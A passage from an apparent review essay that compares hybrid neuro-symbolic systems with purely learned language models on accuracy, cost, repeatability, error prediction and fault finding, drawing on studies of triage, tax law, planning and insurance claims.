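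This comparison is fairly well matched because both versions had the same rules and, at 64 and 96 questions, cost about the same after Handschuh and colleagues accounted for providers' discount on repeated input. But the researchers used their own rule engine on invented interviews, with mostly one family of models. The rules also define the right decision in these interviews, so the symbolic module cannot be wrong. The perfect score therefore shows that the language model rarely misjudged a reply, but a real clinic's rules could have gaps that this kind of test would not reveal.

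In a test with 14 simulated callers to a telephone triage service, the purely learned version was right in 274 of 280 runs, and the hybrid was at first right in 243. The recorded verdicts and reasons showed that all the hybrid's errors had a single cause, in the part that judges the callers' replies. After a correction in one place, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. It was then as accurate as the purely learned version and cost less per call.

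This is good evidence for one step in the argument from separate modules, because readable records let the researchers find the fault directly. It is weaker as a comparison of accuracy, because the researchers improved the hybrid after seeing its results and do not report similarly revising the other system's prompt.

### Lists, quotations and smaller models

The hybrid had a clear advantage when an answer drew on many documents. Handschuh and colleagues used 100 agreements, made up of 376 documents. A language model alone correctly answered questions about single decisions and questions that needed four steps of reasoning. When it had to list every agreement of some kind, it got none of the six lists exactly right, although it ran at low reasoning effort and might have done better with more. The hybrid, in which the model extracted facts from each document and rules compiled the lists, answered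 all ten test questions correctly.

The extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. Even if the hybrid's later answers were free, the hybrid would need to answer about 36 questions to recover the cost of extraction.

The hybrid also made weaker models usable. One model with its reasoning switched off decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid. The researchers then tried six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. One with 9 billion parameters was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid, but none of the six met that standard on its own. The six came from different families and some used reasoning, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

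On easy material, the rules made review slower and more expensive without making it more accurate. A model alone reviewed a set of five documents correctly in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents per case compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. In another test, a model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of the values correctly on its own but only 45% in the hybrid, because a strict rule rejected correct values when the model failed to supply an acceptable quotation. A symbolic check that works as specified can therefore still lower accuracy if it requires something the learned module does badly.

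Some of the benefit comes from dividing the task, not from symbolic reasoning. A model of the same size gained 6 percentage points at sorting messages into 77 categories when it first chose a group and then a category within it. Rules set the order of the two steps, but the language model made both choices. A short script or a second model could presumably have set the same order.

Handschuh and colleagues also cite a hackathon entry that generates civil protection alerts, taking the figures from its result files without rerunning the system. Code prepared each alert with a fixed official term for the hazard, and a language model filled in the rest. The term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely and 71% when a much larger model did. This measure suits the hybrid because its code is designed to insert exact words,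 but exact wording is also a sensible thing to measure in an official warning.

### Rules that decide when not to answer

A system that answers business questions by writing database queries can return a plausible but wrong number, for instance because the company defines "revenue" in two ways. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes an agent that uses rules to prevent such errors. A language model with 7 billion parameters suggests what a phrase means and writes the query. Rules determine whether the agent answers, asks for clarification, declines or refuses. If a phrase matches two definitions in the company's list, the agent asks which one the user means. After running a query, it checks whether the result covers the right period and reflects the required filters.

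Lee compared this agent with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table shows how many of 80 test questions each system handled correctly, calculated from the published rates.

| Type of question | Number | 7B agent with rules | 32B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Unanswerable from the data | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| About data columns that have changed | 8 | 8 | 0 |
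| Asking for something prohibited | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 80 | 43 | 24 |

The two systems did equally well on ordinary questions, so the agent's whole lead came from questions with some kind of trap. The agent also cost 71% less per correct answer. But the larger model received neither the company's definitions nor the rules and checks, so the systems differed in information as well as size. Lee acknowledges this and identifies the missing experiment, which would put the same rules around the larger model.

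Another baseline provides some of the missing evidence. When the small model could retrieve the company's definitions but had no rules around it, it handled only 24 of the 80 questions correctly, and none of the unanswerable ones or those about changed columns, so the definitions alone were evidently not enough. Lee found similar evidence in a test during development, which let the language model choose between competing definitions instead of always asking the user. This avoided a few needless requests for clarification but produced four times as many wrong answers to genuinely ambiguous questions.

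The checks made answers more reliable but did not guarantee that they were correct. They rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong. In the final test, the agent gave 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were correct, but the other 13 were to questions that it should have declined or asked about. Lee had also trained a small statistical model to estimate how far to trust each answer, but it did worse than the hand-written formula it replaced, probably because its training data included only answerable questions.

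The size of the lead is very uncertain. The 80 questions came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the difference of 24 percentage points had a 95% interval from −12.5 to +56.2. Lee also found that five phrases in the agent's vocabulary could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them before the test, but other design decisions made after seeing those questions remained. One person designed the data, the questions, the rules and the scoring.

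### Errors of reading and errors of inference

An answer can be wrong because a system misread the text or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. Suppose a language model understands a share u of the problems and reasons correctly through a share r of those. It then gets about u × r of the answers right. A hybrid that translates a share t of the problems correctly and leaves the reasoning to a solver gets about t right. Ignoring lucky guesses, the hybrid is more accurate if

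t > u × r

For example, with u = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the model alone gets 76% right, and a hybrid with t = 0.9 does clearly better. If a newer model raises r to 0.98, the model alone gets 93% right and the same hybrid does worse. Better reasoning therefore shrinks the hybrid's lead unless translation improves too.

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of error on 240 legal questions that take two to four steps to answer. In some questions, one link in the reasoning is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The study tested a language model alone, the model with retrieved source texts, the model with a solver, and the full system, which adds checks on what the model may pass to the solver. The table shows the percentage of right answers, counting a refusal to answer as wrong.

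| System | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Model with retrieved texts | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Model with solver | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Model with solver and checks | 97.1 | 98.3 |

The model's main weakness here was inference. In all twelve failures the researchers examined, it had skipped exactly one step. The solver could not skip a step, because it derives conclusions only from the facts and rules it receives. The purely learned versions stayed below 80% on the questions with a missing link even with about three times the compute, so compute doesn't explain the difference.

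The additional checks make the system read each text twice, decline to answer if the two readings lead to different results, and restrict which facts the model may add, so that the model cannot enter the conclusion as a premise. These checks did not improve accuracy, and the small difference in the table could be chance. But none of the 233 answers the full system gave was wrong.

Such caution can also mean withholding correct answers. Li and colleagues tested a system that decides whether a contract supports a given statement. They kept both readings fixed and added another check, in which a language model compared the extracted facts with the contract. With a DeepSeek model, the check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both readings had agreed, but also 51 correct ones. With a model called Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. If a correct answer does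 no harm, the check is worthwhile with DeepSeek only if a wrong answer is at least 1.8 times as harmful as no answer. With Seed, a wrong answer has to be at least 2.75 times as harmful.

The benefit on the legal questions depended on the model. The full system was more accurate than the purely learned versions with two models, equally accurate with a third, and 7.9 percentage points less accurate with two others, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B. These last two tended to repeat their mistakes, which probably explains the difference, because repeated readings cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

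On medical calculations, the hybrid with DeepSeek answered only 67% of the questions and got 95% of those right. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, its accuracy was 63.5%, well below the 85.5% that DeepSeek reached alone with the reference texts. When the researchers passed the unanswered questions to DeepSeek alone, the combined system reached 90.4%. They stress that this gain did not come from the checked answers. The combined system still has an advantage for trust if users can see which answers passed the checks, as Li and colleagues recommend.

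The hybrid's largest lead, on mathematical dependencies, is the hardest to interpret. With Seed, the hybrid scored 92.5% and the best purely learned version scored 51%, which is close to chance. The symbolic module followed recorded links between theorems in a proof library, so the test provides little evidence about whether a hybrid is better at finding proofs.

### Translating into logic

Systems that join a language model to a solver became popular in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) describes three early ones. Logic-LM chooses a formal language and solver to suit the type of problem, SatLM writes a specification for a logic solver, and LINC translates sentences into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover. All three use the language model as a translator and leave the inference to a symbolic module. They improved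 on the language models of the time, which reasoned so poorly that a system with a solver could do better even if its translations were mediocre.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that do not run from those that run but mean the wrong thing. The first kind of failure is easy to detect and often easy to repair. Logic-LM returns the solver's error message to the language model and asks it to try again. When Handschuh and colleagues returned faulty rules to a model with the message "expected ';'", it repaired 5 of 10 at the first request, but it repaired all 10 when the message named the correction.

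A translation that runs but has the wrong meaning produces no error message. For example, "the car stops unless the light is green" should be translated as "if the light is not green, the car stops". A careless translator might write "if the light is green, the car does not stop", which sounds similar but does not cover red lights. A solver would accept either version, but with the second, its proof steps would faithfully follow the wrong rule and it could not conclude that the car stops at red.

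*FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes a check for such errors. A program with fixed grammatical rules makes a reference translation of the sentence, and a solver tests whether the language model's translation is logically equivalent to it. This adds a symbolic module where the usual pipeline has none. The check could still go wrong on sentences the grammar misanalyses.

The problem is worse in real documents than in puzzles. Li and colleagues tested Logic-LM and LINC on their contract questions, using two language models with each. Logic-LM scored 0% with both models, while LINC scored 16% with one and 0.2% with the other. The same language models scored about 80% when they answered directly from the contracts. Systems often do badly when rival researchers test them, so these figures may understate how well the two systems can work, but a method that worked on contracts would be unlikely to score zero.

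*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) shows how much the benefit of a solver depends on the task. The study had GPT-4o, which lacks the extended reasoning of later models, either answer directly or write a program for a solver. The first task was a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. A puzzle with six houses and six features per house has more than 10^17 possible arrangements, only one of which fits the clues. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles directly and 71.7% with a solver.

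Their second task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from statements about everyday science. GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it answered directly and 27.4% with a solver. Such texts depend on unstated knowledge. A reader knows that if plants absorb carbon dioxide, there is less of it in the air, but a solver needs this as an explicit rule. The puzzles suit a solver well because they state every rule in short, regular sentences and require a long search.

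The two designs received slightly different help. The solver version had up to ten attempts to fix programs that did not run, and its best score on the puzzles also required a worked example of a good translation. Without the example it scored 38.1%, so most of its improvement over direct answers depended on that example. Even with the example, it solved only 12.5% of the largest puzzles.

### Tax law and newer models

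Recent models reason much better than GPT-4o, so they are a harder test for the hybrid design. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on problems about US tax law in two ways. In one, the model answered directly, with the statutes in its prompt. In the other, the model translated the facts of each case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog program that experts had written from the statutes then worked out the answer.

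The researchers also changed numbers in the statutes and the cases, because the original problems might have been in the models' training data. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of tax amounts that were exactly right.

| Model | Original, direct | Original, with Prolog | Changed, direct | Changed, with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 15 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 83 | 74 | 89 |
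| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 83 | 66 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 88 | 62 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 73 | 81 |

On the original problems, the hybrid's lead fell from 72 percentage points with GPT-4o to 1 with GPT-5.1. The percentages are consistent with a test of 96 problems, so a 1-point lead would be a single problem. The lead was 15 points with GPT-5.2, so it has not shrunk steadily from one model to the next. Nearly all the reduction comes from improvements in the models' direct answers, because the hybrid already scored above 80% with GPT-4o.

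The hybrid's lead was larger on the changed problems for all four newer models, at 8 to 23 points. One explanation is that these models partly remembered the original problems. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this by asking models to pick out the original wording from several paraphrases. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 90% of the time after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4o about 25 to 29%. A published benchmark may therefore understate the hybrid's advantage on new problems.

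However, the comparison also favours the hybrid because experts wrote its rules, while the models answering directly had to interpret the statutes themselves. The researchers used the same Prolog rules to compute the correct answers to the changed problems, so the rules always matched the answer key and the hybrid could go wrong only in translating the case. In practice, a tax office would also have to write the rules, keep them up to date and find mistakes in them.

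The other task was to decide whether a statement about a case follows from the law. On the original problems, all twelve models scored higher when they answered directly, by 1 to 12 points. The difference came from questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, where translation probably loses some of the meaning. On questions that required calculation, direct answers became less accurate when the researchers changed the numbers. GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while the hybrid stayed at 95%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the new questions were harder, since their false statements were only 1 to 5% away from the correct tax.

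An earlier study by Jurayj and colleagues, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarise, let the hybrid decline to answer when its program failed a check. GPT-5 alone got 76% of the tax amounts right and 24% wrong. When it translated both the statutes and the cases, it got 53% right and 13% wrong. With the experts' rules, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and declined the rest. The last version might well be the best of the three for a taxpayer who could face a penalty, although it gave the fewest correct answers.

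In the two studies, the hybrid's accuracy also depended heavily on who built it. On the same original problems, GPT-5 got 50% right in one hybrid and 83% in the other, though both used expert rules. This 33-point gap is far larger than the 3-point gap between the hybrid and direct answers in the newer study. A single comparison can therefore reflect a particular implementation more than hybrids in general.

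### Planning with and without a symbolic planner

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as loading packages onto trucks and delivering them. Symbolic planners have done this for decades, but early language models were very bad at it. One response was LLM-Modulo (2024), in which a language model proposes a plan and a symbolic checker returns any errors so that the model can try again. According to Handschuh and colleagues, a language model alone produced executable plans in about 12% of cases, and feedback from a checker raised this to 82% in one type of problem. In another study they cite, asking a model to correct itself without outside feedback lowered its accuracy, so the checker supplied information that the model could not produce itself.

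The gap has since closed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models without tools on 360 new planning problems of eight types. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best symbolic planner solved 234. The problems were already in the formal language that planners use, so the test required no translation.

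The language models ran on large clusters and used far more energy than the planners. Each planner had one processor core, 8 gibibytes of memory and at most 30 minutes per problem, and typically needed only seconds for the problems it solved. The planners might have solved more problems with more time or memory, so the result shows that language models can now plan, but not that they plan efficiently.

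Symbolic planners also remain more predictable when the names in a problem change. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5 solved 152 problems instead of 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instead of 245. The planners' results could not change, because a planner uses only a problem's formal structure, not the meaning of its words. A company that renamed "truck" to "vehicle 7" in its database might have to retest a language model but would have no reason to retest its planner.

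The experiment did not include a full hybrid, but it ran every plan from a language model through VAL, a symbolic program that checks whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal. Without VAL, nobody could have relied on these plans, some of which ran to hundreds of steps. When a language model can plan successfully, a symbolic module is still needed, to check the plan rather than to find it.

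The two kinds of planner also did well on different problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best symbolic planner solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the symbolic planner solved 31. A system that ran both and kept any plan that passed the check would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, which is the sum of the better scores on each of the eight problem types. It could try the symbolic planner first, since that needs less compute, and call the language model only when the symbolic planner failed.

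## Tests of repeatability, prediction of errors and fault finding

A system can score well on a benchmark and still answer the same question differently when asked again. Users also can't tell from an accuracy score which answers will be wrong, and engineers can't tell which part to repair. Repeatability, error prediction and fault finding therefore need separate tests.

### Why a language model can answer the same question differently

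A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score y for every candidate token and turns the scores into probabilities, using a setting called the temperature, T:

P(token i) = e^(y_i / T) / (sum of e^(y_j / T) over all candidates j)

If two candidates have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 52% and 48%, and the model picks between them at random with those probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring candidate more likely. At temperature zero the model always picks that candidate, so identical input should give identical output.

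In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the result slightly. When the two highest scores are almost equal, this can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ.

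The order of the additions depends on what other users are doing, because a server handles many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gave exactly the same result every time. This contradicts the common belief that the order depends on which processor core finishes first.

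The company then asked a large open-weight model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

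Before this explanation was widely known, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much five models varied at temperature zero in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each, and accuracy on some tasks differed by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never worded all ten responses to a question identically. On a simple logic task, it chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions. Longer responses tended to vary more. A small model run on the researchers' own computers, without the usual server speed optimizations, was fully repeatable.

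Engineers have since reduced how much repeatability slows a server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's output by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower routines, and suggests that this may be why providers rarely offered the option. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems (2.5%). The repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's own method, which fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

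These methods don't help people who use a model through a provider that hasn't adopted them, and some newer models don't let users set the temperature to zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 15 students the same score every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave only 3 students the same score every time, and one student's score varied by 5 points.

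### What a rule engine can repeat

A rule engine given the same facts and rules will normally reach the same conclusion. In a hybrid system, this makes everything after the interface repeatable, but the facts themselves may still vary. In the stopping car, the rule rounds the value of "red light" to "true" or "false", so most small variations have no effect. A change from 0.7 to 0.6999 still gives "true", but a change from 0.5001 to 0.4999 gives "false" and can change the decision from stopping to driving on.

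The output of the reading step can vary greatly between runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a language model that extracts the legal issues from court judgments. In two runs at temperature zero with the same random seed, the model divided only 30 of 50 judgments into the same issues. The two runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with human annotators. Even a perfect rule engine placed after this step would have received different facts in each run for the other 20 judgments.

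The rules can also vary if a language model writes them. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model extracted rules five times from the same 90 paragraphs of a bank's policy. It found 37 different rules, 33 of them in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This variation is easier to control because the bank can choose one version of the rules and keep it, whereas every new loan application needs a new reading.

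Peer and Stabinger's (2025) system *ATA* (Autonomous Trustworthy Agents) uses this difference by handling insurance claims in two stages. Before any claims arrive, a large language model translates the insurer's 20 to 50 pages of terms and conditions into first-order logic, and experts can correct the translation. When a claim comes in, a smaller model identifies the people and things it mentions and the relations between them, such as "Alice is Bob's sister". A theorem prover then determines whether the facts and rules imply that the insurance covers the claim.

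Peer and Stabinger, who work for the company Otera, tested ATA on 600 claims from three private datasets. They ran each system repeatedly at temperature zero. The table shows the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across runs, before any human corrections.

| Type of insurance | Small model alone | Small model with reasoning | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 51.0 ± 0.6 | 65.9 ± 1.2 | 72.9 ± 0.0 |
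| Electronics | 60.7 ± 0.0 | 73.1 ± 1.9 | 74.0 ± 0.0 |
| Dental | 76.1 ± 0.0 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 88.6 ± 0.0 |

ATA's accuracy never varied, but neither did the small model's accuracy on its own on two of the three datasets. The theorem prover is therefore probably not the main source of the repeatability. It more likely comes from the model writing only short answers to simple questions, which fits Atil and colleagues' finding that longer responses vary more. The rules and the prover made ATA 13 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the same model without reasoning, and ATA did not need the long chains of reasoning that vary from run to run.

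A standard deviation of zero also doesn't prove that every claim got the same decision each time, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) found this when GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research papers twice. The overall scores were almost the same, but the model changed its decision on 94 papers. Even if ATA does make the same decision on a claim every time, that decision is wrong for about 27% of the travel claims.

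Peer and Stabinger also had a model rewrite each travel claim in three ways without changing its meaning. The standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0 to 0.15 for ATA and from 1.18 to 1.47 for the model with reasoning. This tests consistency in Gaur and Sheth's sense, and ATA did better, although both increases are small.

The difference was larger when the researchers replaced the language model. Across four models, ATA's accuracy ranged only from 70.2% to 72.9%, while the models on their own ranged from 63.5% to 76.5%. But after Peer and Stabinger corrected the rules by hand, ATA's range widened to between 80.3% and 87.2%. Some of the earlier stability may therefore have come from faulty rules that limited all four models equally.

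Dividing a task into modules does not make it repeatable if the modules are language models. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) compared ways of removing personal details from medical notes, using models set to temperature zero. Scores varied about nine times as much for a pipeline in which one model checked another as for a single pass. The two designs used different models, so the division into modules may not be the only cause.

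### Replaying stored answers

The hybrids that Handschuh and colleagues describe are repeatable for another reason. A separate program calls the language model whenever a rule requires it, stores each answer, and reuses that answer for identical requests unless someone asks for a new one. An auditor can therefore recompute a decision years later, even if the provider no longer offers the model.

Stored answers are also useful for testing changes. Suppose an insurer requires receipts for claims above 500 francs and raises that limit to 600. Its engineers can apply the new rule to last year's claims using the language model's stored answers, and any difference in the decisions must come from the rule. If they ran the model again, they could not distinguish the effect of the new limit from random variation in the model's answers.

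None of this requires a symbolic module. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a recorder for any kind of AI agent, which can rerun a task using stored answers from the model and its tools. It does not guarantee that a provider-hosted model will give the same answers again, because such models change over time, and "re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment". The methods that make the order of additions independent of the batch also work for any language model. A hybrid has a practical advantage if its model calls are short and separate, because most of the stored answers then remain usable when one rule changes. A purely learned system that keeps all its rules in one long prompt needs new answers for every case whenever a rule changes.

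A replay is informative only if people know which conditions stayed the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent with a stored customer record is a different test from rerunning it with a live database. It also recommends comparing more than the final decision, since an agent may reach the same decision after consulting different information. Recomputing a result from stored answers is also easier than obtaining it again from scratch. Li and colleagues provide files that let others recompute their counts without calling a model, but there is no consistent record of when the model gave the stored answers or which exact version it was.

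Replay does not affect accuracy. If a model misses an exclusion in a contract, the system will repeat the mistake until someone requests a new reading.

### Predicting errors

In a hybrid system like the car's, the command is easy to predict from the values at the interface, but those values are much harder to predict from the street. That requires predicting the network's errors, and the rule doesn't help with that. The most useful predictions of perception errors in the earlier sections came from testing the network. For example, Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet reads dark images much less accurately, which helps a pilot know when to be careful.

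Explicit rules help people work out which perception errors matter. Suppose the car's network misses 10 pedestrians in every 10,000, but correctly detects a red light in 4 of those cases. The rule for red lights still stops the car in those 4 cases, so it fails to stop for only 6 pedestrians in 10,000. With a single network that turns images into braking commands, engineers would have to measure this failure rate directly.

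Systems can also try to predict their own errors and decline to answer when they expect one. Li and colleagues' system for legal questions and Jurayj and colleagues' system for tax questions both did this, and gave few or no wrong answers. But a language model without any rules can also answer a question twice and withhold its answer if the two versions differ. To credit the symbolic module, researchers have to compare a hybrid with a purely learned system that declines equally often. Otherwise, the hybrid may make fewer mistakes because it answers fewer questions.

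Disagreement between runs is useful as a warning only if the system varies when it is wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examines this kind of warning in agents built from language models. In a test of 20 questions with five runs each, Gemini 3 Pro at temperature zero took the same sequence of actions in every run of a given question, yet only 75% of its answers were right. Comparing the runs would not have flagged the other 25%. At temperature 0.7 the agent was just as accurate and took about two different sequences per question, so variation between runs could at least give some sign of uncertainty. Repeatability and warnings of error can therefore conflict. A system can have both if it produces its answer at temperature zero and uses extra runs at a higher temperature only to estimate how reliable that answer is.

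A system that declines to answer some cases may also still be unpredictable to people. A user who plans to rely on it wants to know in advance which cases it will get wrong, but a refusal comes only after the user has asked. A direct test would show people new cases, ask them to predict the system's answer and whether it will be correct, and compare how accurately they predict a hybrid and a purely learned system. For the car, the test should include scenes in which the network makes mistakes, because people who have read the rule will easily predict the car's behaviour in the others.

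### Finding faults in rules

Symbolic modules have a clearer advantage in finding faults, because a program can analyse formal rules without running them. Some faults are structural and visible in the rules alone. For example, a rule for claims that are both below 100 francs and above 500 can never apply. Other faults are semantic, and can be found only by comparing the rules with the policy. For example, a well-formed rule might require receipts above 5,000 francs when the limit should be 500.

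Handschuh and colleagues tested this by planting one fault in each of a series of policies. Static checks, which examine rules without running them or calling a language model, found every structural fault at every policy size. Language models reviewed policies written as rules, program code or prompts, and did worse as the policies grew. With 64 rules, they found only 2 or 3 of 10 rules that could never apply when the policies were written as code or prompts. They noticed a missing rule in 3 of 10 policies written as rules and in none written as code or prompts. However, they almost always found contradictory rules and references to unknown facts.

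With ten policies per test, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. Even 65% is well below the result of the static checks. A more important limitation is that structural faults are by definition what these checks look for. Similar tools can find some unreachable statements in ordinary code, so comparing the checks with reviews by language models may exaggerate the advantage of rules over code. The advantage over prompts is more convincing, because no program can check a paragraph of English in the same way.

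Language models can help with semantic faults. In a pilot study, Handschuh and colleagues asked a 20-billion-parameter model to review 20 changes to rule sets, each with a written rationale and a list of the decisions it altered. Half of the changes included one decision that contradicted the rationale. The model found the contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews of these changes and raised a false alarm in one of 30 reviews of the others. The texts were short and the contradictions obvious, so the result shows only that the method can work on easy cases.

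People can also find such faults by comparing the rules with their source. Peer and Stabinger did this for the travel insurance, without looking at the test claims. They found missing clauses, missing concepts and vague definitions. Correcting each kind of fault raised accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points, and together the corrections raised it from 72.9% to 87.2%. This is some of the best evidence for readable rules, since the researchers improved the system by reading them. But they had also designed the system, and an insurance expert without training in logic might find fewer faults.

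Experience with older rule-based systems gives further reason for caution. *Tool Support for Finding and Preventing Faults in Rule Bases* (Zacharias, 2008) drew on a survey of developers, experiments and three development projects to investigate why people think rules are simple to write, yet find them hard to debug and difficult to create without faults. A conclusion can depend on many rules at once, even if each rule is easy to read.

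### Finding the module at fault

When the stopping car fails, the records at the interface make it fairly simple to find which part caused the failure. After the car drives through a red light, an engineer can run the rule again on the recorded values. If the rule produces "stop", something went wrong in passing on the values or the command. If it produces "drive on", the engineer compares the values with the camera image. A mismatch means the network misread the scene; otherwise, the designers wrote the wrong rule. Handschuh and colleagues used much the same method to trace all the errors of their telephone triage system to a single cause.

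In pipelines of learned modules, the cause of an error is often harder to identify. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captioned photographs. One module detected likely words in the image, another combined them into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a third chose the best caption. All three were partly responsible for a caption that mentioned a blender when there was none in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language module had built an implausible sentence around it, and the last module had chosen that sentence.

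Correcting one module could even make the result worse. For another photograph, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people corrected the list, the language module, which gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues note that this can happen when engineers have tuned a later module to suppress an earlier one's mistakes.

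They therefore paid people online to correct each module's output, passed the corrected output to the rest of the system, and asked other people to rate the new captions. Only 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, correcting the language module by 3%, and correcting the final choice by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter most, so without this test they would have put their effort into the wrong module.

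The method needs separate modules with outputs that people can read, but none of the modules has to be symbolic. It therefore supports the value of readable interfaces in general. Readable interfaces alone aren't enough to identify the cause of an error, since the designers had access to all the words and captions and still misjudged which module to improve.

Rules can compensate for errors in the same way. Suppose a car's detector often gives real pedestrians a value of only 0.4, so the engineers lower the threshold in the braking rule from 0.5 to 0.3. Later they install a more accurate detector, which gives pedestrians 0.9 but some lamp posts 0.35. Because the rule still uses 0.3, the car now brakes for those lamp posts. With a rule, the engineers can at least see the threshold and ask why it is 0.3, whereas in a learned module the same adjustment would be spread over many internal settings.

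Research on systems of several language-model agents faces the same problem on a larger scale. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error makes the whole system fail. Researchers measure how often a method identifies the right step and how often it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take dozens of steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared. Knowing the step is usually more useful to an engineer repairing the system.

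Detailed records also help to find faults in these systems. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed runs of agents that answered questions using stored telemetry data. In 123 of them, the final answer had passed its check, so the failure lay elsewhere in the run. In 202 of the 216, the step-by-step records showed at least one failure that the check of the final answer had missed. The agents were language models with tools, so the benefit came from recording the steps and comparing them with stated requirements. A hybrid system without such records and requirements would be as hard to diagnose as any other.

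## Experiments with people who are given symbolic explanations

Most people who depend on an AI system see only its answer and perhaps an explanation. They did not build the system, unlike Peer and Stabinger, who corrected the rules of their own insurance system. Testing whether a rule, a proof or a list of concepts helps these users requires experiments with people.

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. These explanations were faithful because the same rules had produced the answer.

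The computer scientist William Clancey later tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In a 1983 paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he explained why they made poor teaching material. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule left out this reason because MYCIN did not need it to give the right advice. A student who knew only the rule could not judge when to break it, for instance if no other drug could save the child's life. Another rule checked a patient's age before it mentioned alcoholism, only to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank. In the trace, this age check looked just like a condition with a medical purpose.

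### Appropriate reliance

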